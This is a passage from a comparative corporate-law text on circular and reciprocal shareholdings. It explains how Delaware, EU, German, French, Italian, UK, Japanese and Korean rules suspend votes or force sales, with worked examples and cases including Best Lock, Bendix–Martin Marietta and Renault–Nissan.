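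A ring of three has three answers. Let A hold 60% of B, B hold 60% of C, and C hold 60% of A. C's block in A loses its vote only if A controls C, and A controls C only if A's block in B and B's block in C can both vote. The same goes for the other two blocks, so each is silent exactly when the other two can vote:

*c* = 1 − *ab*  
*a* = 1 − *bc*  
*b* = 1 − *ca*

The rule bars a block from voting only when the other two blocks can both vote. If all three could vote, the rule would bar all three. If two or more were barred, the rule would give each of them its vote back, because at least one of the other two blocks would also be barred. The rule can therefore be satisfied only when exactly one block is barred, and it can be any of the three. In a longer ring, exactly one block is again barred, so there are as many possible outcomes as companies.

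The Best companies, at the moment when the lock maker held 54%, fit this pattern.

| Silent block | Who could then control all three companies |
|---|---|
| Lock maker's 54% of the top company | Russell Best, with 28 of the 46 remaining votes |
| Top company's 78% of the middle company | The middle company's public shareholders |
| Middle company's 79% of the lock maker | The lock maker's public shareholders |

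The court's answer is the first row of the table. The plaintiffs' theory, that none of the three blocks could vote, is not in the table because it contradicts the statute's wording, so Chandler was right to reject it. The wording alone doesn't explain why he chose the first row over the other two, but the history of the holdings explains it better. The lock maker was already an indirect subsidiary of the top company when it bought shares in it, so those shares had no vote from the day it got them.

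A court could turn this into a general rule that the older control relationship prevails. The opinion contains no such rule, but its result is consistent with one. The rule would resolve most loops that form over time, but not those in which A and B acquire majorities in each other at the same moment, for example by swapping new shares.

The plaintiffs' approach has some appeal when the two companies are equals, because if both blocks lost their votes, each company's outside shareholders would control their own company. A Delaware court could not reach that result through the majority test as interpreted in *Best Lock*. It would have to find that each block "belongs to" the company that issued it, as Allen did with Health Med's shares.

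Because only shares "entitled to vote" count, a loop can also close with stakes of less than half the issued shares. Suppose A holds 45 of B's 100 shares and B then buys back 15 from other investors. Those 15 have no vote, so A now has 45 of 85 votes, or 53%. B has become A's subsidiary without A buying more shares, and any shares that B holds in A lose their votes.

### Bendix and Martin Marietta

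Two American aerospace companies, Bendix and Martin Marietta, nearly created this problem in 1982. Bendix announced an offer for Martin Marietta's shares on August 25. Five days later, Martin Marietta offered to buy 50.3% of Bendix, and Bendix asked a federal court in Maryland to block the offer. Judge Young compared the contest to the video game Pac-Man, with each company trying to eat the other first (*Martin Marietta Corp. v. Bendix Corp.*, 1982).

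Bendix bought about 52.7% of Marietta on September 17, which brought its stake to more than 58%, and it was still buying. Marietta could not buy the shares that Bendix's shareholders had offered it until their right to withdraw them expired at midnight on September 22. Young refused that day to block the purchase.

Marietta then bought 44% of Bendix for $750 million, by which time Bendix owned 70% of Marietta, according to a wire report in the University Daily Kansan's *News Briefs* (1982). These were very large reciprocal holdings, but Marietta's was not a majority, so the companies did not yet form a loop of majority ownership, although the report described them as owning each other. Investors had earlier offered Marietta about 75% of Bendix's shares, and many of them must have changed their minds before the deadline. Marietta kept its offer open for another 1.9 million shares, enough to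 bring its stake to 50.3%.

If Marietta had bought the Bendix shares, a rule favouring the older control relationship would have helped Bendix, which passed 50% first. But Marietta predicted in its offer document, which Young quotes, that Bendix would be able to buy first but Marietta would probably be able to exercise control first. Young attributed Marietta's advantage to differences between Maryland law, which governed Marietta, and Delaware law, which governed Bendix. He didn't specify the differences in his opinion. A likely one is that a majority in a Delaware company can act by written consent, without waiting for a meeting, unless the company's charter forbids it.

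The two states' laws also complicate the voting question, because the result under each could have depended on the result under the other. Delaware's Section 160(c) applied to votes at Bendix. Whether it barred Marietta from voting its Bendix shares depended on whether Bendix's Marietta shares were entitled to vote under Maryland law.

Bendix also argued that Marietta's directors had a duty to obey their new majority shareholder and drop the counter-offer. Young doubted that Maryland law required this. Even if it did, he thought the directors should consider the wishes of Bendix's shareholders rather than those of its managers, because the shareholders ultimately owned most of Marietta.

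The contest ended before anyone had to work out how circular majority ownership would operate. The Christian Science Monitor's *Allied absorbs Bendix; Martin Marietta goes free* reported that neither Bendix nor Marietta could ultimately vote the shares it controlled. Allied Corporation, which had joined the fight days earlier, took over Bendix at an estimated cost of $2 billion. Marietta stayed independent (Aviation Week, 1982).

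### When there is no outside shareholder

The judge in Maryland could look past Bendix to its shareholders because Bendix had shareholders other than Marietta. The voting bar also depends on there being other shareholders. When it takes votes from one holder, the others gain power only because their own shares still count.

The bar on voting has a greater effect on companies A and B as the outside stake shrinks. The figures below assume that each company has the same number of outside shares and that B cannot vote its block in A.

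| Outside shares in A | B's silent block in A | Outside shares needed to control both boards |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 21 |
| 10 | 90 | 6 |
| 1 | 99 | 1 |

In the last row, a person with a single share in A could elect A's whole board, and that board would vote 99 of B's 100 shares. She would also meet the quorum, because shares that cannot be voted do not count toward it.

Now suppose she owns one share in B instead, and B holds all 100 shares in A. The statute's wording still allows two answers, and the choice between them would decide whether any human shareholder has a say. If A's shares in B can't be voted, she has the only vote in B, and B's board elects A's board. If B's shares in A can't be voted, A has no voters at all, so its directors stay in office and outvote her 99–1 at B's meeting.

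If B buys her share back, each company's only shareholder is the other. Whichever block is barred from voting, the company that issued it has no voters, so its directors stay in office and cast all the votes in the other company. Barring both blocks, as the plaintiffs in *Best Lock* wanted, would leave both companies without voters.

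## European rules against a subsidiary holding its parent's shares

When a loop of companies has no outside shareholders, banning the companies from voting their shares in each other leaves nobody to vote. To prevent such a loop, a law has to stop the companies from acquiring or keeping the shares. European law partly does this by limiting how many of its parent's shares a subsidiary may buy. It also removes the votes from most of the parent shares a subsidiary holds. Legislators wrote these rules mainly to protect creditors.

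### Capital with nothing behind it

Creditors of a limited company can usually claim payment only from the company's assets. Capital maintenance rules protect them by forbidding the company to return to shareholders the part of their money that it has recorded as capital.

Reciprocal holdings can make this protection look larger than it is. Suppose two companies each own buildings and machines worth 500, owe 300 and report capital of 200. Each then issues new shares worth 100 to the other. They need no new money, because the two payments cancel out.

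| | Each company before | Each company after | Both companies added together, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and machines | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Shares in the other company | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Debts | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Capital | 200 | 300 | 600 |

The two companies now report 600 of capital, up from 400, but no new assets back the extra 200. Their creditors are still owed 600 and can still be repaid only from buildings and machines worth 1,000.

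The problem becomes serious if business goes badly. If the buildings and machines lose half their value, each company has 250 worth left, plus shares in the other company that it still records at 100. Its balance sheet shows assets of 350 and debts of 300, so it looks solvent. Together, however, the companies have only 500 to pay debts of 600. The shares are worthless because neither company would have anything left for shareholders after paying its creditors. The accounts should eventually show this, but a bank that lends before they do may rely on a surplus that doesn't exist.

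A company that buys its own shares harms creditors more directly, because its cash goes to a shareholder. In *Trevor v Whitworth* (1887), a company had agreed to buy a shareholder's shares but went into liquidation before paying the full price. His executors claimed the balance. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claim, even though the company's constitution allowed it to buy its own shares. The Lords reasoned that people who lend to a limited company accept that it may lose its capital in trade, but are entitled to assume that it won't return the capital to shareholders.

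### What a company may do with its own shares

EU law has since replaced a flat ban of this kind with conditions. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2017/1132* (2017) sets minimum rules for public limited companies, the form that large listed companies normally use. Each member state has to write the directive's requirements into national law, since a directive does not usually bind companies directly.

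Under Article 59, a company may not subscribe for its own shares, which means taking newly issued shares in return for payment. Article 60 lets member states allow purchases of existing shares if:

- the shareholders' meeting authorises them, for at most five years, and sets a maximum number and a price range
- they do not reduce the company's net assets below its subscribed capital plus any reserves it may not distribute
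- the shares are fully paid up

States may also cap the total, but not below 10% of the capital. If a company buys shares in breach of these rules, it must sell them within a year or cancel them.

Article 63 suspends the votes on any of its own shares that a company holds. If the balance sheet shows the shares as an asset, the company must also set up a reserve of the same size, which it can't distribute. Suppose a company has net assets of 260 and capital of 200, so it may pay out 60. It spends 40 on its own shares and records them as an asset worth 40, so its net assets still appear to be 260. Without the reserve, it could still pay out 60, which would leave real net assets of 160, below its capital of 200. The reserve raises the minimum net assets it must keep to 240, so it can distribute only 20.

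All of this depends on how much capital the company has, and the minimum is only €25,000. A company with the minimum and €50 million in distributable reserves could spend nearly all of the €50 million on its own shares, unless national law set a ceiling. Its creditors could then be almost as exposed as those of the Delaware company with capital of $100,000.

### How Article 67 treats a subsidiary's shares

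A board could avoid these limits by having a subsidiary buy the shares, and until the 1990s EU law did not deal with that directly. It covered purchases by a person acting on the company's behalf, but a subsidiary could claim to be acting for itself. *Council Directive 92/101/EEC* (1992) extended the rules to what its preamble called the "most important and most frequent cases" of purchases by controlled companies. The preamble says the limits on own shares exist to maintain capital and ensure equal treatment of shareholders, and does not mention directors keeping themselves in office.

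The 1992 rule is now Article 67 of the 2017 directive. If company A holds a majority of the voting rights in company B, or can exercise a dominant influence over it, the law treats B's shares in A as if A had acquired them. B therefore may not subscribe for new shares in A. Its purchases of existing shares need the same authorisation as A's own purchases and count toward the same limits. The shares carry no votes, and B must dispose of any it bought unlawfully.

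Article 67 thus protects creditors where Delaware's limit on spending does not, but only when one company controls the other. In the balance-sheet example, each company owns a third of the other if they issued the new shares at book value. If neither dominates the other, Article 67 does not apply, and they can report the extra 200.

### Dominant influence

The phrase "dominant influence" suggests a test of actual power rather than a count of votes. For example, A might hold 45% of B while thousands of small investors hold the rest and rarely attend meetings. A would win nearly every vote and choose B's board. Delaware's majority test would let B vote its shares in A, but a test of dominant influence could stop it.

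The directive does not guarantee that result, however. Member states may define dominant influence themselves, but their definitions must at least cover cases where A is a shareholder in B and either has the right to appoint or dismiss a majority of B's board or controls a majority of B's votes under an agreement with other shareholders. A state could therefore leave out the company with 45% and still comply.

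### Exceptions and choices

Member states have other choices too, the most important of which concerns indirect control, where A controls B and B controls C. If a state suspends the votes on C's shares in A, it doesn't have to apply Article 67's full rules to them. The Council's 1992 preamble describes this suspension as a minimum measure. In these cases, a state can in effect adopt a voting bar like Delaware's without the limits that protect creditors.

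States may also let B keep shares in A that it acquired before A controlled it. Those shares lose their votes, and A counts them when calculating how much it can spend on its own shares. Two further exceptions allow a subsidiary to hold its parent's shares for someone outside the group, or in its business as a professional securities dealer. The directive does not require states to suspend the votes in those two cases.

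As an alternative to forced sale, Article 67 also lets a state suspend the votes and make the parent's directors buy the shares from the subsidiary at the price it paid. The directors are exempt only if they prove that the parent played no part in the subsidiary's purchase. This requirement restores the subsidiary's money and gives directors a strong reason not to break the rule. But the directors then own the shares, and nothing in Article 67 stops them from voting. Delaware's courts would probably object to this less than one might expect, because their concern was with votes on shares bought with the company's money.

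The Council gave states until January 1, 1995 to put the rules into force. Belgium could wait until 1998 to suspend the votes on existing holdings, as long as a company's subsidiaries together held no more than 10% of its votes. The preamble refers to the risk of disturbing a state's financial market because of its "economic structure", which suggests such holdings mattered to Belgian companies.

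A company can also help a friendly investor buy its shares by lending the money. Under Article 64 of the directive, states that permit such loans must require fair terms, advance approval by the shareholders' meeting and a reserve for the amount of the loan. Article 67 covers a subsidiary's purchases and holdings, but its wording does not cover a subsidiary's loans. It would not have covered the loan that helped Russell Best win control of the top company, because the lender was the lock maker two levels below. National law can go further, as in the UK, which generally forbids a public company's subsidiaries from financing purchases of the parent's shares.

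### Germany

Germany limits a subsidiary's holdings of its parent's shares and bars the subsidiary from voting them. Section 71 of its Stock Corporation Act lists the purposes for which a company may buy its own shares and generally caps the total at 10% of the capital. Section 71d applies these limits to companies that the parent controls or holds a majority stake in, and counts their shares toward the parent's 10% cap. Under section 71b, a company has no rights from its own shares, including votes and dividends, and section 71d extends this rule to shares held by subsidiaries.

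German law defines control broadly. Under section 17, a company is dependent if another can exert a dominant influence over it, directly or indirectly. The law presumes dependence when the other has a majority stake, which under section 16 can be a majority of either the capital or the votes. Marvin Speiser's arrangement relied on Health-Chem having 95% of Health Med's equity but only 9% of its votes. If the 95% had also been a majority of Health Med's nominal capital, German law would have presumed that Health Med was dependent on Health-Chem, and a court would not have needed to ask whom the shares really belonged to.

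A company or subsidiary that buys shares unlawfully has one year to dispose of them. If it acquired them lawfully but the total exceeds 10%, it has three years to sell the excess. The company must cancel any of these shares still held after the deadline.

Section 136(2) deals with shares held by outsiders. It voids any contract that obliges a shareholder to vote as the company, its boards or a dependent company instructs, or to support whatever the boards propose. German managers therefore can't sell a block of shares to a friendly investor and hold the buyer to a promise of support. They can still choose an investor who is likely to support them anyway, because the section applies only to contracts.

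### France

The main French rule on subsidiaries, article L233-31 of the Commercial Code, bars companies that an issuer controls, directly or indirectly, from voting their shares in the issuer. As in Delaware, these shares do not count toward the quorum.

French law defines control more broadly than Delaware's majority test does. It covers a majority of the votes, a majority obtained through an agreement, and the power to appoint or dismiss most of the board. It also covers a company whose votes in practice decide the outcome of another's shareholder meetings. The law presumes control when a company has more than 40% of the votes and no other shareholder has more. In the earlier example, A's 45% of B would usually be enough to stop B from voting its shares in A.

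Article L233-31 does not require the subsidiary to sell its shares in the parent, but France's separate ban on reciprocal holdings above 10% may. That ban applies whether or not either company controls the other.

### Italy

Article 2359-bis of Italy's Civil Code bars a subsidiary from voting at its parent's meetings and limits its holding of the parent's shares. The subsidiary may buy those shares only with its own distributable profits and available reserves, and it must set aside a reserve equal to their value. If the parent raises capital from the public, the parent and its subsidiaries together may hold no more than a fifth of the parent's capital.

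Under article 2359, a company controls another if it holds a majority of the votes, holds enough votes to exercise a dominant influence, or has a dominant influence through a contract. A supplier that depends completely on one customer's orders might therefore count as the customer's subsidiary even if the customer owned none of its shares. Neither Delaware's majority test nor the British definition would cover that supplier.

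A shareholders' meeting must authorise the purchase. Lawyers usually take this to mean the subsidiary's meeting, which weakens the safeguard because the parent's directors normally control most of the votes there. The penalties for unlawful purchases are stricter. The subsidiary must sell the shares within a year. If it doesn't, the parent must cancel them and reduce its capital. If the parent's shareholders don't act, its directors and statutory auditors must ask a court to order the reduction.

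### The United Kingdom

Britain has banned subsidiaries from holding their parents' shares since 1948, long before the EU rule, and has kept the ban since leaving the EU. Section 136 of the Companies Act 2006 provides that a company cannot be a member, or registered shareholder, of its own holding company. Any issue or transfer of the parent's shares to the subsidiary is void, so the subsidiary never acquires them, whereas in Germany or Italy it owns them until it sells them. Section 144 extends the ban to anyone holding shares as the subsidiary's nominee.

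The British definition of a subsidiary is narrower than the German or French one. Under section 1159, the parent needs a majority of the votes, alone or through an agreement with other members, or the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board. A subsidiary's own subsidiaries count too. A company with 45% of the votes does not qualify as a parent just because it wins every vote in practice. The ban on holding a parent's shares has exceptions for some trustees and securities dealers. Under section 137, a company may also keep shares that it acquired before it became a subsidiary, but it can't vote them.

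The last exception can be valuable to a board. In *Acatos & Hutcheson v Watson* (1995), a listed company planned to buy another company whose only asset was a large block of the listed company's shares. The court held that the listed company would not be unlawfully buying its own shares. A company could therefore spend its money on a block of its own shares by buying the company that held them, although those shares could no longer be voted.

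| Country | Type of rule | Test of control | Shares held in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Limit on holding, generally 10%, and voting bar | Majority of capital or votes, or dominant influence | Sell within one year or cancel |
| France | Voting bar, with a separate 10% ban on reciprocal holdings | Majority of votes, board appointments or control in practice; presumed above 40% if nobody has more | No sale under L233-31, but the separate ban may require one |
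| Italy | Limit on holding and voting bar | Majority of votes, or dominant influence through votes or contract | Sell within one year or cancel, by court order if necessary |
| UK | Holding ban, with a voting bar for shares held earlier | Majority of votes or right to appoint most of the board | The issue or transfer is void |

### The Delaware cases under European law

The European rules are broader than Delaware's for ordinary subsidiaries. They protect creditors as well as voters, and several of them recognise control without a majority of the votes. Delaware's law covers more of the unusual structures. Its courts can ask whether shares "belong to" the company in substance, and since 2021 its statute has expressly covered partnerships and other entities, whereas Article 67 applies only when the holder is a limited company or a comparable foreign one.

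The *Best Lock* case, where the lock maker bought 54% of the top company, shows the difference between limiting a holding and suspending its votes. British law would have made the transfers void, and German law would have kept the whole group's holding to 10% in most circumstances. Under either law, Russell Best could not have used the lock maker's money to shrink the number of voting shares until his 28% became a majority. But the top company controlled the lock maker only through the middle company, so Article 67 would let a member state suspend the votes without limiting the holding. French law under L233-31 would also have suspended the votes on the 54%. With those votes suspended, Best would have had 61% of the remaining votes, as he did in Delaware.

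German law also bars both blocks from voting when two companies each hold 60 of the other's 100 shares, whereas Delaware's majority test leaves open which block may vote. The bar applies because section 19(3) of the German act treats each company as both controlling and dependent when each has a majority stake in the other. The outside shareholders of each company therefore choose its board, which is the result the plaintiffs in *Best Lock* wanted. Each company must also reduce its stake to 10 shares or fewer.

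British law normally prevents such a loop. If A already holds 60 of B's 100 shares, B is its subsidiary, and any transfer of A's shares to B is void. But there is an exception for shares a company acquired before it became a subsidiary. A and B could each hold exactly 50 of the other's 100 shares, which is not a majority, and then each buy back its remaining 50 shares from outsiders. Each would then be the other's only shareholder, although neither received any shares while it was the other's subsidiary. The outsiders would have to agree to sell, and the companies would need enough money to pay them. Section 136 would not undo the resulting loop, and section 137 would only remove the two companies' votes, with no outside shareholders left to vote instead.

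Section 71d of the German act covers holding shares as well as buying them, so two German companies in this position would have to sell. But their managers would be responsible for arranging the sale, and neither company would have an outside shareholder with a reason to insist on it.

### The proposed EU company form

In March 2026, the European Commission proposed the EU Inc., a new type of company that founders could choose in any member state (*The 28th Regime Corporate Legal Framework*, 2026). It would need no minimum capital. According to the European Parliament's summary, capital maintenance would apply only to the extent that a company chose to build up capital.

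Before any distribution, the directors would instead have to certify that the company's assets exceed its debts plus any capital it has, and that it can pay its debts as they fall due over the next 12 months. The second test would help with paper capital, because a company can't easily pay its suppliers with shares it has swapped with another company, even though those shares may look good on its balance sheet.

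Under the European Commission's proposal, an EU Inc. could not subscribe for its own shares. It could buy existing ones with distributable funds but would have no rights from them while it held them. The proposal sets no general limit on such holdings, and its chapter on financing has no equivalent of Article 67. Each member state would choose a national company type, and the law for that type would apply to matters the proposal does not cover. A subsidiary's freedom to hold shares in an EU Inc. could therefore depend on where the EU Inc. was registered. If a state chose its private company, the shares might get less protection than those of a public company, because Article 67 covers only shares in public companies.

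The proposal may not become law in this form, or at all. The Council of the EU announced the national governments' negotiating position on October 23 (*EU Inc*, 2026). Enriques, Nigro and Tröger write in *Brussels should withdraw EU Inc before it goes off* (2026) that this version leaves many gaps to national law, and that the Parliament's lead negotiator wants to ban EU Incs from listing their shares. They also doubt that the EU has chosen a valid legal basis. By the end of November, campaigners for the new company form had asked the Commission to withdraw the text, according to Bologa's *Europe’s EU Inc. Runs Into Trouble* (2026).

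## Reciprocal holdings without control: Japan's one-quarter rule and its counterparts

Two companies that each hold a large minority stake in the other fall outside the rules about subsidiaries, because neither controls the other. Their boards still have an obvious reason to vote for each other's re-election. Japan, Korea, France, Germany and Italy therefore regulate such pairs by setting thresholds, which run from 3% to 25%. The consequences of crossing a threshold range from losing some votes to having to sell the shares.

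### Whose votes disappear

Article 308(1) of Japan's Companies Act generally gives shareholders one vote per share. In the version published by Japanese Law Translation, a government website, a shareholder cannot vote if the company whose shares it holds may have "substantial control" over it, either because that company holds a quarter or more of the shareholder's votes or for other reasons. So if A holds at least a quarter of the votes in B, B cannot vote its shares in A, but A can still vote its shares in B.

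The rule bars B from voting its shares in A, but lets A vote its large stake in B, because that stake gives A's directors some influence over B's board, and therefore over how B votes when they stand for re-election. B's votes could therefore entrench them. A's votes at B's meeting raise the same concern only if B also has a large stake in A.

In the table, A and B have 100 shares each, with one vote per share.

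| A's shares in B | B's shares in A | B's votes at A's meeting | A's votes at B's meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 25 | 24 | 0 | 25 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, each board can still count on 24 votes from its partner. If A buys one more share in B, B loses all 24 of its votes in A.

Suppose B holds 24% of A and wants to replace A's directors. The directors can use A's money to buy a quarter of B before the election, and B then cannot vote its shares in A. Legislators wanted to stop managers from collecting friendly votes, but managers can also use the rule to remove hostile ones, as the directors of the metals company Korea Zinc did under Korea's version.

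### What counts toward the quarter

For the one-quarter test, Article 67 of the Ministry of Justice's *Regulations for Enforcement of the Companies Act* (2006) adds the holdings of A's subsidiaries in B to A's own. If A has 15 of B's 100 votes and its subsidiary S has 10, the total is 25, so B cannot vote its shares in A.

The addition works in only one direction. If B also acquires a quarter of A, A can no longer vote its 15 shares in B. But the wording of Article 67 does not stop S from voting its 10, unless B also has a quarter of the votes in S. A group can therefore keep some votes by placing its shares in a subsidiary.

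Under Article 2 of the *Companies Act* (2005), a subsidiary is a company whose management another company controls, even without a majority of its votes. A 40% stake can be enough if, for example, the parent's people also fill most of the board seats. Horiuchi (2006), of the Daiwa Institute of Research, pointed out that this definition was wider than the old Commercial Code's, so more companies could lose their votes when the new Act took effect.

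Under the Act, "other reasons" can establish "substantial control", but the ministry defines the term, and its regulations use only the one-quarter test. A supplier that gets all its orders from A can therefore vote its shares in A as long as A's group has less than a quarter of the supplier's votes. The ministry could add other grounds by amending the regulations, without a new statute.

Votes can count toward the quarter even if nobody may cast them. The Japanese text of Article 67 includes votes barred by Article 308(1) itself and votes barred by similar rules in other laws, including foreign ones. (The English translation is garbled here and seems to omit the first group.) This avoids the puzzle that Delaware's majority test creates when two companies each hold 60% of the other. In Japan, neither company could vote its shares in the other, so each company's outside shareholders would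 choose its board.

### The date of the count

According to Horiuchi, Japanese law had no clear rule before 2006 about when to measure the stakes. The company now normally measures them on the record date, which determines who may vote at a meeting. But if a later change gives a shareholder votes or takes them away, and the company learns of it before settling the meeting's date and agenda, it uses the day it learned of the change. It may also take account of later events before the meeting.

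The word "may" leaves a decision to the company, and in practice to its directors. A board that found a hostile company on the shareholder register at the record date could apparently still buy a quarter of that company and refuse its votes. The hostile company could ask a court to set aside the result as grossly unfair, but the directors would already be in office by then.

### When nobody else can vote

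Article 67 makes an exception for a shareholder when no other shareholder can vote on a proposal. The shareholder then keeps its votes on that proposal, which matters for fully closed loops.

Suppose A and B hold all the shares in each other. Delaware's voting bar would leave one of them without any voters. Japan prevents this deadlock with an exception that lets each company vote its shares in the other because nobody else can. Both companies could then hold valid meetings, at which each board would re-elect the other.

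The result changes if an outsider holds even one share. If a woman owns one share in B, A owns the other 99, and B owns all 100 shares in A, she can vote at B's meeting. The exception therefore does not apply to A there, A's 99 votes remain barred, and she elects B's board by herself. B is A's only shareholder and can vote at A's meeting, so the board she elected also chooses A's board, which gives her control of both companies. The Japanese wording allows no other outcome, while Delaware's statute leaves the outcome open on these facts.

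### Japan's ban on holding a parent's shares

A fully closed loop would also break Article 135 of the Companies Act, which forbids a subsidiary from acquiring shares in its parent, with exceptions for mergers and similar transactions.

Both this ban and the threshold rule date from a 1981 reform of the Commercial Code. Before then, as Hashimoto (1982) explains, most scholars thought that a wholly owned subsidiary could not buy its parent's shares, because the parent would in substance be buying its own shares. They disagreed about subsidiaries in which the parent held 80% or 90%. The reform settled the matter by applying the ban wherever the parent held a majority of the subsidiary's shares. Hashimoto found only two American states, California and Ohio, whose statutes expressly restricted a subsidiary's purchases of its parent's shares in the same way as a company's purchases of its own.

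Article 135 is less strict than it sounds. A subsidiary that lawfully acquires its parent's shares must sell them "at an appropriate time", with no fixed deadline. The fine for breaking the rule is at most 1 million yen.

Pairs of companies that each hold a majority of the other have existed in Japan since the reform. Asatsuma's note on a 2012 Tokyo judgment describes two family companies, the first holding 83.8% of the second and the second holding 74.7% of the first. The dispute was about how to value the shares for inheritance tax after a family member died in 2004, not about whether the companies could hold them. If every share carried one vote, the one-quarter rule would have barred both companies from voting their shares in each other. The holders of the other 25.3% of the first company would then have had all the votes in it, and the holders of the other 16.2% of the second would have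 had all the votes there.

Japan's government began reviewing the Companies Act in 2025, concentrating on share issues, shareholders' meetings and how companies can identify the investors behind nominee shareholders. The one-quarter test was not among the main topics at the start, but better information about investors would make the test easier to apply, because a company has to know about stakes to add them up.

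### Korea's lower threshold

Korea's parliament adopted a similar rule in 1984 with a much lower threshold. Under Article 369(3) of the Commercial Act, as translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI), company B loses its votes in company A if A holds more than one tenth of B's issued shares. Shares held by A's subsidiaries count too, even if A itself has none.

Korea's test counts issued shares, whereas Japan's counts votes. A could therefore stop B from voting its shares in A by buying B's non-voting shares, even though those shares would give A no influence over B. Korea's lower threshold also makes the rule cheaper to use. If all of B's shares together are worth 1,000, A needs to spend slightly more than 100 in Korea and 250 in Japan, assuming A pays the market price and each share has one vote.

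Under Article 342-3, a company (A) that acquires more than 10% of another (B) must notify B without delay. B then knows that its votes in A are at risk. B can't restore them by buying more of A, but if it acquires more than 10% of A, A loses its votes in B.

Korea also forbids a subsidiary to acquire its parent's shares, subject to exceptions such as mergers. A subsidiary that acquires shares under an exception has six months to sell them. For this purpose, a subsidiary is a company in which the parent's group holds more than half of the shares. Chambers' *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025* (2025) describes the one-tenth rule as an increasingly important way to defend control.

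### France, Germany and Italy

French law goes further and bans the holding. Under article L233-29 of the Commercial Code, a joint-stock company may not own shares in another company that holds more than 10% of its capital. The two companies can agree on how to comply. If they don't, the one with the smaller stake must sell all of it, or, if the stakes are equal, each must reduce its stake to 10% or less. A company that has to sell has a year to do so and cannot vote those shares in the meantime.

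Suppose A holds 12% of B and B holds 8% of A. Without an agreement, B must sell its whole 8%. But A could agree to sell 2% instead, and both could then keep and vote their remaining shares. Article L233-30 applies similar limits when one of the two is another type of company, such as a private limited company.

Under section 19 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act, two German companies have reciprocal holdings only if each owns more than 25% of the other. Section 328 then limits the rights each company can exercise, including votes, to 25% of the other's shares. The limit takes effect once a company knows about the reciprocal holding or has received formal notice of the other's stake. A company is exempt if it gave notice of its own stake before either of these happened.

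German law is stricter about elections to a listed company's supervisory board. These votes matter most for entrenchment, because the board appoints and oversees the managers. A company that knows about the reciprocal holding cannot vote in those elections at all, even if it gave notice first. Suppose A holds 40% of B, B holds 30% of A, both are listed and A gave notice first. A can vote all its shares on a merger, and B can vote 25% of A's shares out of the 30% it holds. Neither can vote in elections to the other's supervisory board.

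Italy's rule for listed companies, in article 121 of its Consolidated Law on Finance, has the lowest threshold, which lawmakers set at 3% for most companies in 2016. If two companies' stakes in each other both exceed the threshold, the company that crossed it later cannot vote the excess shares and must sell them within 12 months. If it doesn't, it loses the votes on its entire stake. The shareholders of both companies can approve a higher limit in advance, generally 5%. The rule does not apply if a company crossed the threshold through a public offer for at least 60% of the other's ordinary shares.

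| Country | Trigger | Who loses what | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | A has 25% or more of B's votes | B loses its votes in A | No special notice; investors in listed companies report stakes above 5% |
| Korea | A has more than 10% of B's issued shares | B loses its votes in A | A must notify B |
| France | A has more than 10% of B, and B holds shares in A | The smaller holder sells, unless the two agree otherwise, and has no votes until then | Investors in listed companies report stakes above 5% |
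| Germany | A and B each have more than 25% of the other | Rights above 25%, except for the first to give notice; at listed companies, all votes for the supervisory board | Each must notify the other |
| Italy (listed companies) | Both stakes exceed the threshold, generally 3% | The later to cross it loses the votes on the excess and must sell it | Investors report stakes above 3% |

### Renault and Nissan

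The French carmaker Renault rescued Nissan in 1999 and by 2002 held about 44% of it. Nissan took 15% of Renault in return but could not vote those shares, because Renault's stake in Nissan was above the 40% at which French law presumes control. Renault could still vote its Nissan shares to help choose Nissan's board.

If the French ban on reciprocal holdings above 10% had applied too, Nissan would have had to sell its stake unless the companies agreed on another solution. Nissan kept all 15% for more than 20 years, so in practice the ban did not apply to a Japanese shareholder.

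Japan's threshold rule gave Nissan a possible way to retaliate. At 15%, Nissan was ten percentage points short of the level at which Renault would lose its votes in Nissan. The French voting bar would not have prevented this, because the Japanese regulations count votes that foreign law has silenced. Shares that carried no votes at Renault's meeting could have taken away all of Renault's votes at Nissan's. (The test counts votes, and from 2016 some long-held Renault shares carried two, so Nissan might have needed slightly more or less than 25% of the shares.)

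Nissan might even have regained its votes at Renault. French law barred Nissan from voting there only while Renault controlled Nissan, and it would have been hard to argue that Renault still had control through its votes if Renault could no longer cast them. Nissan could then have voted 25% of Renault's shares. No court had to decide this, because Nissan never bought the shares.

The possibility still gave Nissan bargaining power. In December 2015, during a dispute over the French government's influence at Renault, Renault promised not to interfere in Nissan's governance. If Renault broke the promise, Nissan could buy more Renault shares without Renault's consent.

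Renault and Nissan rebalanced their holdings in November 2023. According to RushLane, each kept a 15% voting stake in the other and accepted limits on selling its shares or buying more. Renault moved another 28.4% of Nissan's shares into a French trust that votes neutrally, but kept the right to dividends and sale proceeds. Because Renault now controlled only 15% of Nissan's votes, the French presumption of control no longer applied and Nissan could vote its Renault shares. The limit on buying more shares also prevented Nissan from raising its stake in Renault to 25%.

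In March 2025, Renault and Nissan agreed that each could reduce its stake in the other to 10%. Renault Group (2025) then announced that it would treat its Nissan shares as a financial asset from June 30, because the terms for exercising its rights had changed. Until then it had used the equity method, the usual accounting treatment for a company that the investor influences but does not control. Renault had therefore accounted for Nissan for years as a company it did not control, even though French company law treated Nissan as controlled by Renault.

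Renault's remaining votes still mattered in June 2026. *Alliance Renault-Nissan* (Koskas, 2026) puts Renault's stake at that time at about 36% of Nissan's capital. Nissan reported that its shareholders had elected 11 of the 12 board candidates and rejected Motoo Nagai, a former banker at Mizuho, Nissan's main lender. Renault had withheld its support because it doubted his independence. According to the Kyodo news agency, cited by the Thai agency InfoQuest, Renault's abstention probably caused his defeat. The adviser Institutional Shareholder Services had also recommended voting against him, so Renault's abstention may not have been decisive by itself.

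An abstention can defeat a candidate because Japanese law normally requires a majority of the votes present at the meeting. Suppose 80 of every 100 votes are present, and Renault holds 15 of those 80 and abstains. The candidate then needs 41 of the other 65, or 63%. If Nissan had owned a quarter of Renault, Renault's 15 votes would not have counted as present, and 33 of the 65 would have been enough. The one-quarter rule could therefore have helped Nissan's board elect a candidate whom its largest shareholder did not support.

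### Percentages and control compared

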